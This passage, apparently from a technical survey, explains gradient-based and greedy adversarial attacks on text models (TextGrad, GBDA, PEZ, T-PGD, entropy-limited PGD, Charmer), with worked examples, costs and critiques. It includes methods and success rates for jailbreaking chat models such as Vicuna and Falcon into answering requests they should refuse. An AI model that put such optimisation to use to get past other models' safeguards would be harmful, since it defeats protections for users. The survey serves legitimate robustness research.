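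Steps that are too large cause a different problem. With the original gradient, (−0.4, −0.2, 0.3), any step size of 4 or more sends the weights straight to the corner (1, 0, 0). One noisy gradient then eliminates "ideal", which had a weight of 0.3. The weights can still leave the corner if a later gradient favours another candidate. But every draw that edits this position now contains "spotless", so the search computes gradients only around that word. If the linear estimate undervalues "ideal", the weights stay in the corner and the search never runs the classifier on the better word.

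Hou and colleagues rescale each gradient to length 1 and then use a step size of 0.8 for both sets of weights, so the size of a step does not depend on how steep the loss is. If the three numbers in the example were the whole gradient, its length would be about 0.54, and the rescaled step would give weights of about (0.75, 0.25, 0), slightly further than the step of size 1. In a longer text, many positions share the gradient's length of 1, so the weights at each position move less.

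With steps of constant length, the weights can keep moving back and forth around a good solution. Xu and colleagues avoid this with a step size of $200/\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$, which falls from 200 at the first step to about 14 at the 200th. These step sizes are not comparable with 0.8, because their update does not rescale the gradient.

### The fluency term

TextGrad minimises the margin loss together with a term for fluency. A masked language model gives each word in its context a probability, and the negative logarithm of that probability, $\ell_{\mathrm{mlm}}$, is larger for words that fit less well. The fluency term adds up the increases caused by the edits:

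$$\ell_{\mathrm{reg}} = \sum_i z_i \sum_j u_{ij}\,\big(\ell_{\mathrm{mlm}}(s_{ij}) - \ell_{\mathrm{mlm}}(x_i)\big)$$

Suppose the masked model gives "perfect" a probability of 20%, "ideal" 10% and "spotless" 5%. Replacing "perfect" with "ideal" adds 0.69 to the fluency term, and replacing it with "spotless" adds 1.39. While the classifier still gives the right label, the margin loss may move weight towards "spotless". Once the margin loss reaches zero, the fluency term moves weight towards "ideal" or back towards "perfect". If that restores the correct label, the margin loss becomes positive again.

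If a candidate is more probable than the original word, its contribution to the term is negative, so the term favours the edit even if it has no effect on the classifier. The term also scores each replacement separately, so it cannot detect two new words that clash. Hou and colleagues partly make up for this by measuring the perplexity of each successful draw with the language model GPT-2 and keeping the draw with the lowest. Perplexity is low when the model assigns high probability to the text as a whole. They then report fluency as perplexity under a larger model of the same family, so this selection improves their fluency figures.

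A fluent edit can still change the correct label. "Bad" fits most sentences as well as "good" does, and the WordNet filter removes only the antonyms that WordNet lists. Hou and colleagues gave four annotators 100 film-review sentences that TextGrad had edited successfully, mixed with BAE-R's edits of the same sentences. BAE-R is a greedy attack that also takes its candidates from a masked model. On average, the annotators gave the original label to 43.5% of TextGrad's texts and 39.75% of BAE-R's. By this measure, more than half of TextGrad's successes in the sample were not adversarial edits. The annotators judged sentiment without seeing the original sentences, so some of the disagreement may come from sentences that were unclear before the edit.

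### From weights to a text, and the published settings

Hou and colleagues run 20 steps with 20 draws each, then draw 20 texts from the final weights. If none of them changes the classifier's label, the search restarts from different initial weights, up to 10 times. They report an average of 1.6 to 1.8 restarts and say that most attacks succeed with one or none. Five steps were enough to outperform the best query-only attack on each of their datasets.

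A draw can exceed the perturbation budget even when the weights satisfy it, because the constraint on $\tilde z$ limits only the average number of edits. If all 20 position weights in the review are 0.1, a draw contains two edits on average, but about 32% of draws contain three or more. The problem shrinks as the weights approach 0 and 1. Xu and colleagues also draw 20 times at the end of their search and choose the best result only from the draws within the budget. A tester who uses TextGrad should apply the same check, or some of its successes may use more edits than the other attacks were allowed.

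To find out which parts of the method mattered, Hou and colleagues removed the restarts, then also the random draws. They attacked BERT classifiers on five tasks, three of which use pairs of texts. In MNLI and RTE, the classifier predicts whether one sentence follows from another, and in QNLI it predicts whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

| Task | Full TextGrad | Without restarts | Without restarts or draws |
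|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 93.5% | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| MNLI | 94.1% | 91.9% | 85.4% |
| RTE | 71.9% | 67.4% | 59.0% |
| QNLI | 70.5% | 65.3% | 55.1% |
| News topics (AG News) | 74.5% | 68.9% | 54.2% |

Without restarts, the success rate falls by 2 to 6 percentage points. Removing the draws as well lowers it by a further 6 to 15 points, so computing gradients at real texts contributes more than restarting. Removing the draws might matter less in a search that kept its restarts, since these could make up for some of the failures. The experiment does not include a version that fixes the positions first, so it does not measure how much TextGrad gains by choosing positions and words together.

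### Choosing position and content together

The two choices depend on each other because the effect of editing a position depends on the substitute. Suppose deleting "perfect" from the review would lower the classifier's confidence more than deleting any other word, but all its substitutes barely change it. A search that ranks positions by deletion would start with "perfect". TextGrad's weight for "perfect" responds to the candidates drawn there, so it would tend to fall while the weight of a position with better substitutes rose.

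*Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations* (Srikant, Liu and colleagues, 2021) measured the benefit more directly, by attacking a model that predicts a function's name from its code. The edits, such as renaming variables and inserting print statements, don't change the program's main behaviour. An earlier attack had picked the places to edit at random and optimised only the new content. Srikant and colleagues optimised the places too, using the same $z$ and $u$ variables as TextGrad, and updated the two sets either together or alternately.

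Some of their runs also smoothed the loss by averaging it over ten slightly shifted copies of the weights. The table shows the share of correctly predicted name tokens that each attack turned into errors when it edited one or five places.

| Search | Python, 1 | Python, 5 | Java, 1 | Java, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random places, optimised content | 19.9% | 37.5% | 22.9% | 33.2% |
| Both optimised together | 23.3% | 42.0% | 23.3% | 33.7% |
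| Both optimised in turn | 23.2% | 43.5% | 26.0% | 33.4% |
| Together, with smoothing | 24.0% | 48.7% | 26.7% | 38.3% |
| In turn, with smoothing | 30.3% | 51.7% | 29.1% | 40.5% |

Choosing the places raised the success rate by 3 to 6 points on Python programs. On Java programs it added at most 3 points, and less than half a point with five edits. Smoothing added more in most cases, but no run combined smoothing with random places, so the bottom rows do not measure the value of choosing places. When Srikant and colleagues chose both places and content at random, the model made no errors.

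Updating the position weights and candidate weights in turn takes two gradient computations per round instead of one, but on Python with five edits it levelled off after about three rounds, while updating them together took nearly ten. TextGrad updates both sets together, so alternating updates would be natural to try on text. The appendix by Srikant and colleagues mistakenly swaps the two projections, applying the budget to the candidate weights and the total of 1 to the position weights.

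### Requirements and cost

TextGrad needs white-box access and a candidate list for every position. If a word that would change the label is missing from the list, the method cannot find it, however many steps it takes. It also only replaces words, and Hou and colleagues note that it cannot make insertions, deletions or changes to whole sentences.

The table gives the compute used by the published settings on the 20-word review, at 5 billion FLOPs per forward pass and with each gradient counted as three passes.

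| Part of the search | Forward passes, or equivalent | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| One step, with 20 gradients | 60 | 0.3 trillion |
| 20 steps | 1,200 | 6 trillion |
| 20 final draws | 20 | 0.1 trillion |
| One complete run | 1,220 | 6.1 trillion |
| Ten complete runs | 12,200 | 61 trillion |

These totals leave out the masked model and GPT-2, which add little. With the average number of restarts, a TextGrad search takes as much compute as about 2,000 to 3,400 forward passes, depending on whether the average counts the first run. Trying all 19,201 texts with at most two edits would take 96 trillion FLOPs, six to ten times as much as an average TextGrad search. But it is certain to find the best edit, so a tester who allows only two edits could reasonably prefer it. With five edits there are about 1.6 billion texts to try, while a TextGrad run takes the same compute as before. Adding candidates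 barely changes the compute for a run either, because each backward pass gives a gradient for all of them.

Hou and colleagues measured how long each attack took per film review. TextGrad took 3.65 seconds on average, three greedy attacks took between 1.0 and 1.7 seconds, and a gradient attack that samples from the whole vocabulary took 11.4 seconds. They allowed the query-only attacks up to 2,000 queries per text, while a TextGrad search with ten runs does about six times that much work. The texts that need so many runs are the hardest to attack, so a comparison of success rates should allow the other attacks a similar amount of work on those texts.

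## Rounding a relaxed solution back to text

Many relaxations compute the loss on a blend of tokens, so the loss usually rises when the tester turns the blend into a text. TextGrad limits this rounding gap by computing its loss on real texts sampled from the relaxed weights.

### A toy case

Suppose a text has one free position and only two tokens, A and B, can fill it. The optimiser gives A the weight $p$ and B the weight $1-p$, and the loss is

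$$L(p) = (p - 0.5)^2$$

An even mixture has a loss of 0, but each real token has a loss of 0.25. The table shows gradient descent from $p = 0.9$ with a step size of 0.1, where rounding picks the token with the larger weight.

| Step | $p$ | Loss of the mixture | Rounded text | Loss of the rounded text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.160 | A | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.631 | 0.017 | A | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.543 | 0.002 | A | 0.25 |
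| 20 | 0.505 | 0.00002 | A | 0.25 |

The loss of the mixture falls almost to zero while the text it rounds to never changes. This can happen because the network's later layers may respond to the average of two embeddings differently than to either token alone.

### GBDA: optimising a distribution over texts

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduces the Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA), which searches for a probability distribution whose samples are adversarial edits. GBDA keeps a score $\Theta_{ij}$ for every position $i$ and every vocabulary token $j$. The softmax function turns the scores at each position into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

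To get a gradient during the search, GBDA draws blends instead of real tokens, from a distribution called the Gumbel-softmax:

$$\tilde\pi_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{ij} + g_{ij})/T\big)}{\sum_{v} \exp\big((\Theta_{iv} + g_{iv})/T\big)}$$

Here $g_{ij}$ is random noise and $T$ is the temperature. The noise is distributed so that each token has the highest score with probability equal to its softmax probability. A lower temperature gives the top token more weight in the blend. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1 after the noise is added, their weights are 55% and 45% at a temperature of 5, 73% and 27% at 1, and 99.995% and 0.005% at 0.1.

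At a high temperature, the toy problem returns because most blends are close to even and have a loss near 0. At a very low temperature, every blend is nearly a real token whatever the scores, so the average loss is about 0.25, the true value for the texts. But a low temperature also weakens most gradients. In the example with scores of 2 and 1, a small change in a score moves the weights over 400 times less at a temperature of 0.1 than at 1. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes the same effect in FinBERT, a classifier of financial text with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. A score of 20 for the original token and 0 for the rest gives the original 99.994% of the weight, so the derivative of the softmax is almost zero.

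GBDA starts with a score of 12 or 15 for each original token and 0 for the others. With FinBERT's vocabulary, this would keep each token with a probability of 84% or 99%. The search then runs as follows:

1. Draw 10 blends and compute a margin loss on each, plus penalties for low fluency and for loss of meaning.
2. Update the scores with Adam, a gradient method that adapts the step for each parameter to the recent size of its gradients.
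3. After 100 iterations, draw up to 100 real texts from the softmax probabilities and stop at the first one that the model misclassifies.

Repeated drawing works best when the distribution is concentrated. Suppose only one combination of 20 tokens changes the label. If each of those tokens has a probability of 95%, a draw contains all 20 about 36% of the time. At 80% each, this falls to 1.2%, and 100 draws would miss the combination about 31% of the time.

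In Guo and colleagues' own tests on 1,000 texts per task, GBDA reduced the accuracy of BERT from 95.1% to 2.5% on news topics and from 97.3% to 4.7% on Yelp reviews. The search took about 20 seconds per text. These tests had no limit on the number of changed tokens, because GBDA only penalises changes in meaning. It also cannot insert or delete tokens.

Hou and colleagues measured a success rate of 85.7% for GBDA and 93.5% for TextGrad on film reviews. On MNLI the rates were 93.4% and 94.1%, so the gap between the methods depends a good deal on the task.

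A drawn token sequence may also change when it is converted to text and tokenised again. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the tokens "jui" and "cy" spell "juicy", which the model's tokeniser splits into "juic" and "y". This affected about 2% of tokens. They computed their results after retokenising the text, which is the right check for anyone who tests a model through a text interface.

### PEZ: computing gradients at real tokens

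Wen, Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, keep a continuous solution but never compute the loss on it. Their method, PEZ, stores a free embedding vector for each position. With $P$ for these vectors, $E$ for the table of real token embeddings and $\gamma$ for the step size, one iteration is

$$P' = \mathrm{Proj}_E(P), \qquad P \leftarrow P - \gamma\, \nabla_{P'} \mathcal L(P')$$

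At each step, PEZ rounds each stored vector to the nearest real token, computes the gradient at those tokens, and uses it to update the stored vectors. At the end, it rounds the stored vectors once more.

Storing $P$ lets small steps add up, whereas a method that rounds the solution itself after every small step would keep returning to the same token. If two tokens sit at 0 and 1 on a line and the gradient favours moving right by 0.1 at each step, PEZ moves from 0 to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on, and at 0.6 the nearest token is the one at 1. In Wen and colleagues' text classification comparisons, the methods that round every step used learning rates of 1, 3 and 10, while PEZ used 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

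PEZ computes losses only on real texts, so a low loss never comes from a blend of tokens. In the toy case, starting from $p = 0.75$ with a step size of 0.1, it moves towards B until $p$ falls to 0.45. The nearest token is then B, whose gradient points back towards A. PEZ keeps switching between A and B, and the loss is 0.25 each time. The drawback is that PEZ computes the gradient at the nearest token but applies it to the stored vector, where the slope may be quite different.

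The nearest token also depends on the measure of distance. From the point (2, 0), a token at (2, 1.5) is closer in a straight line than one at (5, 0), but the token at (5, 0) has the higher cosine similarity. *Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers* (2022) rounds by cosine similarity and notes that the search can come back to a text it has already reached. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) runs PEZ for 3,000 steps and returns the best prompt found rather than the last, since a later text may be worse than an earlier one.

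Wen and colleagues designed PEZ to find useful prompts, not to attack models. They searched for eight-token prompts that would make an image generator reproduce a given picture, and scored how similar the generated image was to the original. On pictures from the LAION collection, PEZ scored 0.697, and two methods that round at every step scored 0.689 and 0.688.

Their classification tests give a better idea of how much accuracy is lost by requiring real text. They trained ten free embedding vectors to go in front of each input to GPT-2 Large, and used PEZ to find ten real tokens to go there instead. Accuracy with the free vectors and with PEZ was 93.4% and 88.1% on film reviews, 94.7% and 87.7% on Amazon reviews, and 92.8% and 77.1% on news topics. These differences may be larger than the loss from rounding a blend of tokens, because free vectors need not be averages of real tokens and PEZ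 may have missed better texts.

### T-PGD: decoding with a masked language model

A nearest-token rule treats each position separately and ignores grammar. T-PGD (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!*) instead uses the output layer of a masked language model to turn a changed representation into words. It runs mostly on a local copy of BERT that the tester has trained on a similar task. T-PGD needs only labels from the model under test, not white-box access.

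The search goes through these steps:

1. Mask one random word of the text, compute the token embeddings, and add a small amount of random noise.
2. Pass the embeddings through the first $m$ layers of the local model and decode the result into a text.
3. If the text is new and closer in meaning to the original than every earlier candidate, query the model under test.
4. Stop if the label changes, the similarity is above a threshold, and no word has been swapped for its antonym.
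5. Otherwise, use the local model's gradient to update the change to the embeddings, $\delta$, and decode again.

The update rescales the gradient $g$ to length 1, takes a step of size $\alpha$ and keeps the change within a radius $\varepsilon$:

$$\delta_i = \mathrm{Proj}_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon}\Big(\delta_{i-1} + \alpha\, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}\Big)$$

If the change leaves the permitted radius, T-PGD restarts it from new values instead of moving it to the nearest permitted point, as projection usually does. Like PEZ, T-PGD takes each step from the continuous vectors rather than the decoded text, so several small steps can add up to a new word.

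The decoder may alter a sentence even when $\delta$ is zero. To limit this, Yuan and colleagues add a reconstruction term that favours changes from which the decoder can still recover the original words. They also choose which layer to decode from for each task, because a later layer keeps the text closer to the original but lowers the success rate.

The preprint of the same paper, *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!* (2021), reports success rates of 94% to 97% on film reviews against four classifiers. With random noise in place of the gradient, the attack still succeeded on 47% to 57% of texts, so the gradient accounts for nearly half of the successes and the decoder's rewriting can account for the rest. Removing the reconstruction term raised the success rate against BERT from 97% to 100% but lowered the similarity score from 0.92 to 0.79.

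Three human judges gave the original label to 92% of unaltered reviews, 68% of T-PGD's edits and 48% of edits by BERT-Attack, a greedy attack. Up to a third of T-PGD's successes in that sample may therefore have changed the correct label. In one published example, a review compares a film to a "high school film project", and the edit replaces "high" with "unique".

### PGD with an entropy limit

*Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) again uses weights on a simplex, but with the whole vocabulary as candidates at each position. The method computes the gradient on the blend of candidates, updates the weights with Adam and projects each position's weights back onto the simplex. It then limits how evenly those weights may be spread.

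Their measure of spread is the Gini index, also known as the Tsallis entropy of order 2:

$$S_2(p) = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

The Gini index $S_2$ is 0 for a one-hot vector and 0.5 for an even mixture of two tokens. In the toy case, the loss of a mixture is exactly $0.25 - S_2/2$, so the rounding gap is half the index. Limiting the index to 0.2 would reduce the largest possible gap from 0.25 to 0.10.

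Geometrically, rows with a low index lie far from the even mixture at the centre of the simplex. For a row $s$ with $k$ non-zero weights, let $c$ be the even mixture of those $k$ tokens. The row meets a limit of $S$ if its distance from $c$ is at least

$$R = \sqrt{1 - S - \tfrac{1}{k}}$$

If the point is less than $R$ from $c$, the entropy projection moves it straight outwards from $c$ to distance $R$, then repeats the simplex projection if any weight has become negative.

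For example, the row (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) has an index of 0.54. With a limit of 0.3, the outward move gives about (0.79, 0.28, −0.06), and the simplex projection turns this into (0.76, 0.24, 0), whose index of 0.37 is still above the limit. Applying both projections again gives (0.82, 0.18, 0), which has an index of 0.3. Geisler and colleagues accept that a row may need more than one pass because the search applies the projection at every step. Their printed pseudocode reverses the comparison with $R$, so a program that followed it would leave evenly mixed rows unchanged and blur one-hot rows.

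The method can also change the length of the text. Each position has a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1 that controls how much it influences the other positions. A language model combines information across positions using attention weights, and adding $\log m_i$ to position $i$'s attention score multiplies its weight by $m_i$ before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. If three tokens have attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first has $m = 0.5$, the weights become 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27. At $m = 0$ the token has no influence, as if the optimiser had deleted it. The optimiser updates $m$ by gradient steps and clips it to $[0, 1]$.

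The entropy limit tightens gradually at the start of the search. After that, both the learning rate and the entropy limit follow cosine annealing with warm restarts. The learning rate falls along a cosine curve, then jumps back up and begins another cycle. The large steps after a restart can move the weights away from a poor corner of the simplex, and the small steps that follow let them settle.

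After every step, the optimiser picks the token with the largest weight at each position and runs the model on the resulting text. It keeps the text with the lowest loss so far and returns it at the end. If no better text appears for a set number of steps, the search restarts from the best one. Each step therefore needs one gradient computation and one extra forward pass, which together take about as much compute as four forward passes.

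Geisler and colleagues compared this method with GBDA and GCG on Vicuna 1.3 7B, Falcon 7B and Falcon 7B Instruct. The prompts were 100 requests that a model should refuse, and the loss measured how unlikely the model was to produce the start of a chosen answer. They ran everything on a single A100 graphics processor with 40 GB of memory. They report that PGD was as effective as GCG and took as little as a tenth of the time. The table gives their results on Vicuna.

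| Method | Success rate after 60 seconds | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87% | 28.2 |
| GCG | 83% | 0.3 |
| GBDA | 40% | 29.3 |

The authors ran this comparison themselves, and some of their choices favour PGD. They ran PGD on 25 prompts in parallel and divided the running time among the prompts. Memory limits restricted GCG to 256 candidates per step on Vicuna and 160 on the Falcon models, below its usual 512. They tried 128 settings for PGD and described no similar tuning for GCG, although they tuned GBDA at least as much as PGD. They counted an attack as successful if the answer passed a pattern-matching test, which does not check the answer's content.

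The entropy projection is a prominent part of the method but had only a small measured effect. The mean cross-entropy on Vicuna was 0.092 without variable length or the entropy projection, 0.085 with variable length alone, and 0.078 with both. The standard errors were between 0.009 and 0.014, so these differences could be due to chance. Geisler and colleagues attribute most of the gain over GBDA to the choice of relaxation. They point out that the Gumbel-softmax produces concentrated samples without concentrating the underlying distribution.

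### Comparing step sizes and temperatures

The published step sizes look similar, but they apply to different quantities.

| Method | What the optimiser updates | Step size | Control on blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | Token scores | 0.3 with Adam | Temperature |
| PEZ | Embedding vectors | 0.1 with AdamW, a variant of Adam | Loss computed only at real tokens |
| T-PGD | Changes to embeddings | Constant length $\alpha$ | Decoder and reconstruction term |
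| PGD for language models | Token weights | Tuned, in cosine cycles, with Adam | Entropy limit |

With a steady gradient, Adam changes each parameter by about the learning rate at every step, so a GBDA score can move by about 0.3 per step. If two scores move in opposite directions, another token can overtake an original token that leads by 12 in about 20 steps, or one that leads by 15 in about 25. A change of 0.3 in a simplex weight would be almost a third of its range. PEZ's learning rate of 0.1 has to be judged against the distance between token embeddings, which differs between models. *AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models* (2026) keeps the original rate of 0.1 in its version of PEZ for image classification.

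Only GBDA has a temperature, and Guo and colleagues give no value for it, so anyone who reimplements the method has to choose one. Lowering the temperature makes the samples more like real tokens but leaves the scores unchanged. Tightening the entropy limit changes the weights, so it also makes the final choice of token clearer. Either setting can keep the search near its starting text if it is strict from the start.

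### Recognising a rounding gap

A rounding gap appears in the search log when the relaxed loss keeps falling but the loss of the rounded text stays level. To detect it, the tester has to round the solution at regular intervals and run the model on the result. PEZ gives only the loss of the rounded text, so the tester also has to run the model on the stored continuous vectors to measure the gap. A low relaxed loss alone is not evidence that the model has a weakness, since nobody can type a blend of tokens.

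The relaxed loss also helps distinguish a rounding gap from other failures. If it does not fall either, the step size or the loss function is a more likely cause. If it falls but the weights are still spread over many tokens, a tighter entropy limit or a lower temperature may help. If the weights are already close to one-hot and the text is still poor, the search has probably settled on a poor choice of tokens and needs a restart.

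For one prompt on Falcon 7B Instruct, Geisler and colleagues found that the projections reduced the number of tokens with non-zero weight from about 65,000 to about 10 per position. The search still sometimes needed many more steps to find a better text, and they concluded that effective real prompts are much harder to find than relaxed ones.

### Later relaxations

*Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* (2024) starts with weights spread over many tokens and gradually makes them sparse. The method limits the number of tokens in the blend, whereas Geisler and colleagues limit the Gini index. It uses a learning rate of 10 and a momentum of 0.99, so each step includes 99% of the previous one. Under a steady gradient, the steps grow to 100 times their initial size.

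The method tests a rounded text at every step, for up to 5,000 steps from each of 16 starting points. This takes at most 240,000 passes if a backward pass counts as one forward pass, as it does in the paper. The paper lists 2.57 million passes for standard GCG, but 500 steps of 512 candidates need only about 257,000, so the exponent appears to be a misprint. The full method therefore saves little computation if it runs to the end, though it stops as soon as one start succeeds. A two-stage version runs GCG for 100 more steps from the best tokens found, and according to the paper it uses 67% as much computation as standard GCG.

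*Claudini* (2026) reports new attack algorithms produced by automated research. One of them uses the same sparse approach but picks the largest weight at each position before making the weights sparse, rather than after. It also keeps the best real text found across all its parallel solutions. The results apply to sequences of tokens, and some of these would split into different tokens after conversion to text, a problem that Guo and colleagues checked for in GBDA.

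Exponentiated gradient descent changes how the optimiser stays on the simplex. *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent* (2025) multiplies the weights by a factor that depends on the gradient, instead of subtracting the gradient from them:

$$x_{n+1} = \frac{x_n \odot \exp(-\eta \nabla F(x_n))}{z_n}$$

Here $F$ is the loss, $\eta$ is the step size, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $z_n$ is the sum we divide by to make the result add up to 1. To handle several positions at once, the method adds a projection that makes each row sum to 1. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the division alone keeps a single probability vector on the simplex, so the program doesn't need to sort the vocabulary.

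For the earlier weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for "spotless", "ideal" and "complete", with a gradient of (−0.4, −0.2, 0.3) and a step size of 1, the multiplicative update gives about (0.59, 0.29, 0.12), while ordinary projection gave (0.7, 0.3, 0). The multiplicative update never removes a candidate completely, so a later gradient can still bring "complete" back. But it doesn't favour a single token. In the toy case it would also settle on the even mixture, so it needs an extra rule to close the rounding gap.

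Another approach has a language model put the relaxed solution into words. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) searches for the prompt behind a set of generated data. In one of its methods, the optimiser adjusts a continuous prompt for 250 steps, a model expresses it as text, and the next round starts from that text. The study also ran GCG, GBDA and PGD with an entropy limit on prompts of about 30 tokens. On A100 processors, a run took 4.0 hours with GCG and 2.2 with GBDA. These times do not show which method finds better texts with equal compute. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 optimisers, including continuous relaxations, on language models with equal compute.

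## Greedy search over characters and words

Greedy search has no rounding gap, because every candidate it scores is a real text. Researchers use the name for three different procedures, which can return different edits for the same text. One may need nearly ten times as many queries as another.

### Three greedy procedures

Each procedure can score a text by one minus the probability of the correct label. An edit's gain is how much it raises this score.

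The simplest procedure scores every edit once:

1. Run the model on every text that differs from the original by one permitted edit.
2. For each word, record the substitute with the largest gain.
3. Make the *k* edits with the largest gains together and run the model on the result.

Another scores all the candidates again after each edit:

1. Run the model on every permitted edit of the current text.
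2. Make the edit with the highest score.
3. Stop if the label has changed or the budget is spent. Otherwise, return to step 1 with the new text.

The cheapest uses an importance ranking:

1. Delete each word in turn, run the model, and order the words by how much their deletion raises the score.
2. Try every substitute for the top word and keep the best one.
3. Leave that edit in place and do the same for the next word, until the label changes or the budget is spent.

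Suppose the tester may change two words of the 20-word film review, which the classifier gives an 18% chance of being negative. Three of the review's words are worth editing.

| Edited words | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| "perfect" | 20 |
| "moving" | 18 |
| "music" | 14 |
| "perfect" and "moving" | 22 |
| "perfect" and "music" | 33 |
| "moving" and "music" | 29 |

An attack that scores the edits only once changes "perfect" and "moving", which takes the review to 40% negative, so it fails. An attack that re-scores after each edit also starts with "perfect", but by the second round editing "moving" would add only 2 points, while editing "music" would add 13. It edits "music", reaches 51% and changes the label. If "moving" and "music" are the words whose deletion has the largest effects, an attack that ranks words by importance edits those two and stops at 47%.

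Scoring each edit once and choosing the *k* with the largest gains would give the best result if the gain from a set of edits were the sum of their separate gains. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, show that gains add up this way when a linear approximation replaces the classifier.

### Beam search

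Beam search extends the re-scoring procedure to *b* texts. In each round it tries every permitted edit of each text, pools the results and keeps the *b* with the highest scores. With *b* = 1 it is the same as the re-scoring procedure. In the running example, a beam of 200 would keep every text with one edit, so the second round would try every pair of edits and find the best one.

A narrow beam can fill up with near-copies. If four substitutes for "perfect" have the four highest scores, a beam of four keeps only texts in which that word has changed. A tester can prevent this by limiting how many texts in the beam have the same word changed.

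### What the procedures cost

The table gives the number of queries for two edits to the review, with 10 substitutes for each word and at most one edit per word.

| Procedure | Calculation | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Importance ranking by deletion | 20 + 10 + 10 | 40 |
| Scoring once | 200 + 1 | 201 |
| Re-scoring after each edit | 200 + 190 | 390 |
| Beam search with *b* = 4 | 200 + 4 × 190 | 960 |
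| Trying every permitted text | | 19,201 |

One TextGrad run takes about as much compute as 1,220 queries. This is three times as much as re-scoring and thirty times as much as the importance ranking. With five edits, re-scoring takes 900 queries and the ranking takes 70.

The gap in query count between re-scoring and ranking widens on longer texts. According to Yoo and colleagues, the number of queries grows with $W^2T$ for re-scoring and $WT$ for importance ranking, where $W$ is the number of words and $T$ is the number of substitutes per word. If an attack can change at most 10% of the words in a 200-word review, or 20 words, re-scoring takes up to 38,100 queries and ranking takes 400.

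In their printed pseudocode, beam search's main loop condition is reversed, so a literal copy would stop before the first round. The version for importance ranking ends the whole search at the first word without a permitted substitute, when it should skip to the next word. Both greedy versions also make the best available edit even if it lowers the score, which wastes part of the budget. A program can avoid this by including the unchanged text among the candidates.

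Randomness in the model can also mislead a greedy search. Lei and colleagues left 5% dropout on during their attacks. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network, so the same text can get a different score each time. They suggest that this noise can hide the gain from replacing a single word. A search that picks the highest of 200 noisy scores also tends to favour edits that scored well by chance.

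### Ways to rank the words

A tester can measure a word's importance by deleting it or by replacing it with the unknown-word token, which keeps the other words in their places. With white-box access, a tester can also rank all the words with a single backward pass, using the length of the gradient at each word.

These rankings ignore a word's substitutes, but a method called PWWS considers them. It multiplies the effect of replacing a word with the unknown token by the largest gain from any of the word's substitutes. For the review, computing this ranking takes 20 + 200 = 220 queries, more than the first round of re-scoring.

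Editing the words in random order needs no ranking, so Yoo and colleagues use it as a baseline. On a very small query budget, it can be ahead of a ranked search, because ranking the review by deletion takes 20 queries and a random-order search edits two words with that many. Roth and colleagues also list searches that go through the words in text order, which saves the same 20 queries.

### Greedy Attack: ranking characters once

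A text has many more characters than words, so re-scoring takes much more computation when the search edits characters. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, avoid most of this computation by ranking positions by importance. Their Greedy Attack masks each position in turn with a neutral padding symbol and selects the *k* positions where masking makes a wrong label most likely. It then goes through those positions one by one, trying every permitted symbol and keeping the best.

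With $d$ positions, $m$ permitted symbols and $k$ edits, the search takes about $d + km$ queries. For a 280-character news item, an alphabet of 69 symbols and five edits, that is 280 + 5 × 69 = 625 queries. Re-scoring every replacement at every position after each edit would take about 96,000.

Yang and colleagues attacked a convolutional network that read news items character by character and sorted them into four topics with 90.09% accuracy on the test items. When the attack changed five characters in each item, the network did no better than random selection, which would be right 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues measured how often the network kept its original prediction, and a change to any other topic counted as a success for the attack. A score of 25% therefore means that the attack failed on about a quarter of the items, not that the network's answers had become random. A stronger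 search could push the score below chance.

In one item, the edits included changing "satellite" to "satihlhte", and the label changed from Business to World. People classified the edited news items about as accurately as the originals. The second-best method in this test was a version of the score-once procedure, which masks each character separately and then masks the *k* most influential ones together.

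The word version of the attack is a less reliable measure of robustness. In 2018 it drew substitutes from the 500 most common words without checking whether they preserved the meaning. One edit to a positive text replaced "subtle" with "worst", which could also change a human reader's judgment of the text. The 2020 journal version by Yang and colleagues limits the substitutes to words with similar embeddings.

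The journal version also gives a mathematical reason for the ranking. The best result from masking up to *k* positions is at least as good as the best result from masking one, so ranking positions by their separate effects maximises a lower bound on the true objective. But this bound leaves out what the other *k* − 1 changes contribute, so it does not show how close the attack comes to the best set of positions. The journal version also corrects an equation in the 2018 version that reversed the ranking.

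### Charmer: re-scoring a shortlist of positions

Greedy Attack only replaces characters, and it never updates its ranking. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, remove both restrictions with an attack called Charmer. It treats insertions, deletions and replacements as a single operation. The program first puts a placeholder before, between and after the characters, so "mood" becomes "·m·o·o·d·". It then changes one of these nine positions and removes the remaining placeholders:

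- Changing "d" to "P" replaces a letter and gives "mooP".
- Changing the last placeholder to "y" inserts a letter and gives "moody".
- Changing "m" to a placeholder deletes a letter and gives "ood".

Different changes can produce the same text. For example, deleting either "o" from "mood" gives "mod". A text of $n$ characters has $2n + 1$ positions, each of which can hold any character of the alphabet or a placeholder. With 95 printable characters, a 100-character text therefore has up to 201 × 96 = 19,296 candidates for a single edit, and up to about 380 million for two edits.

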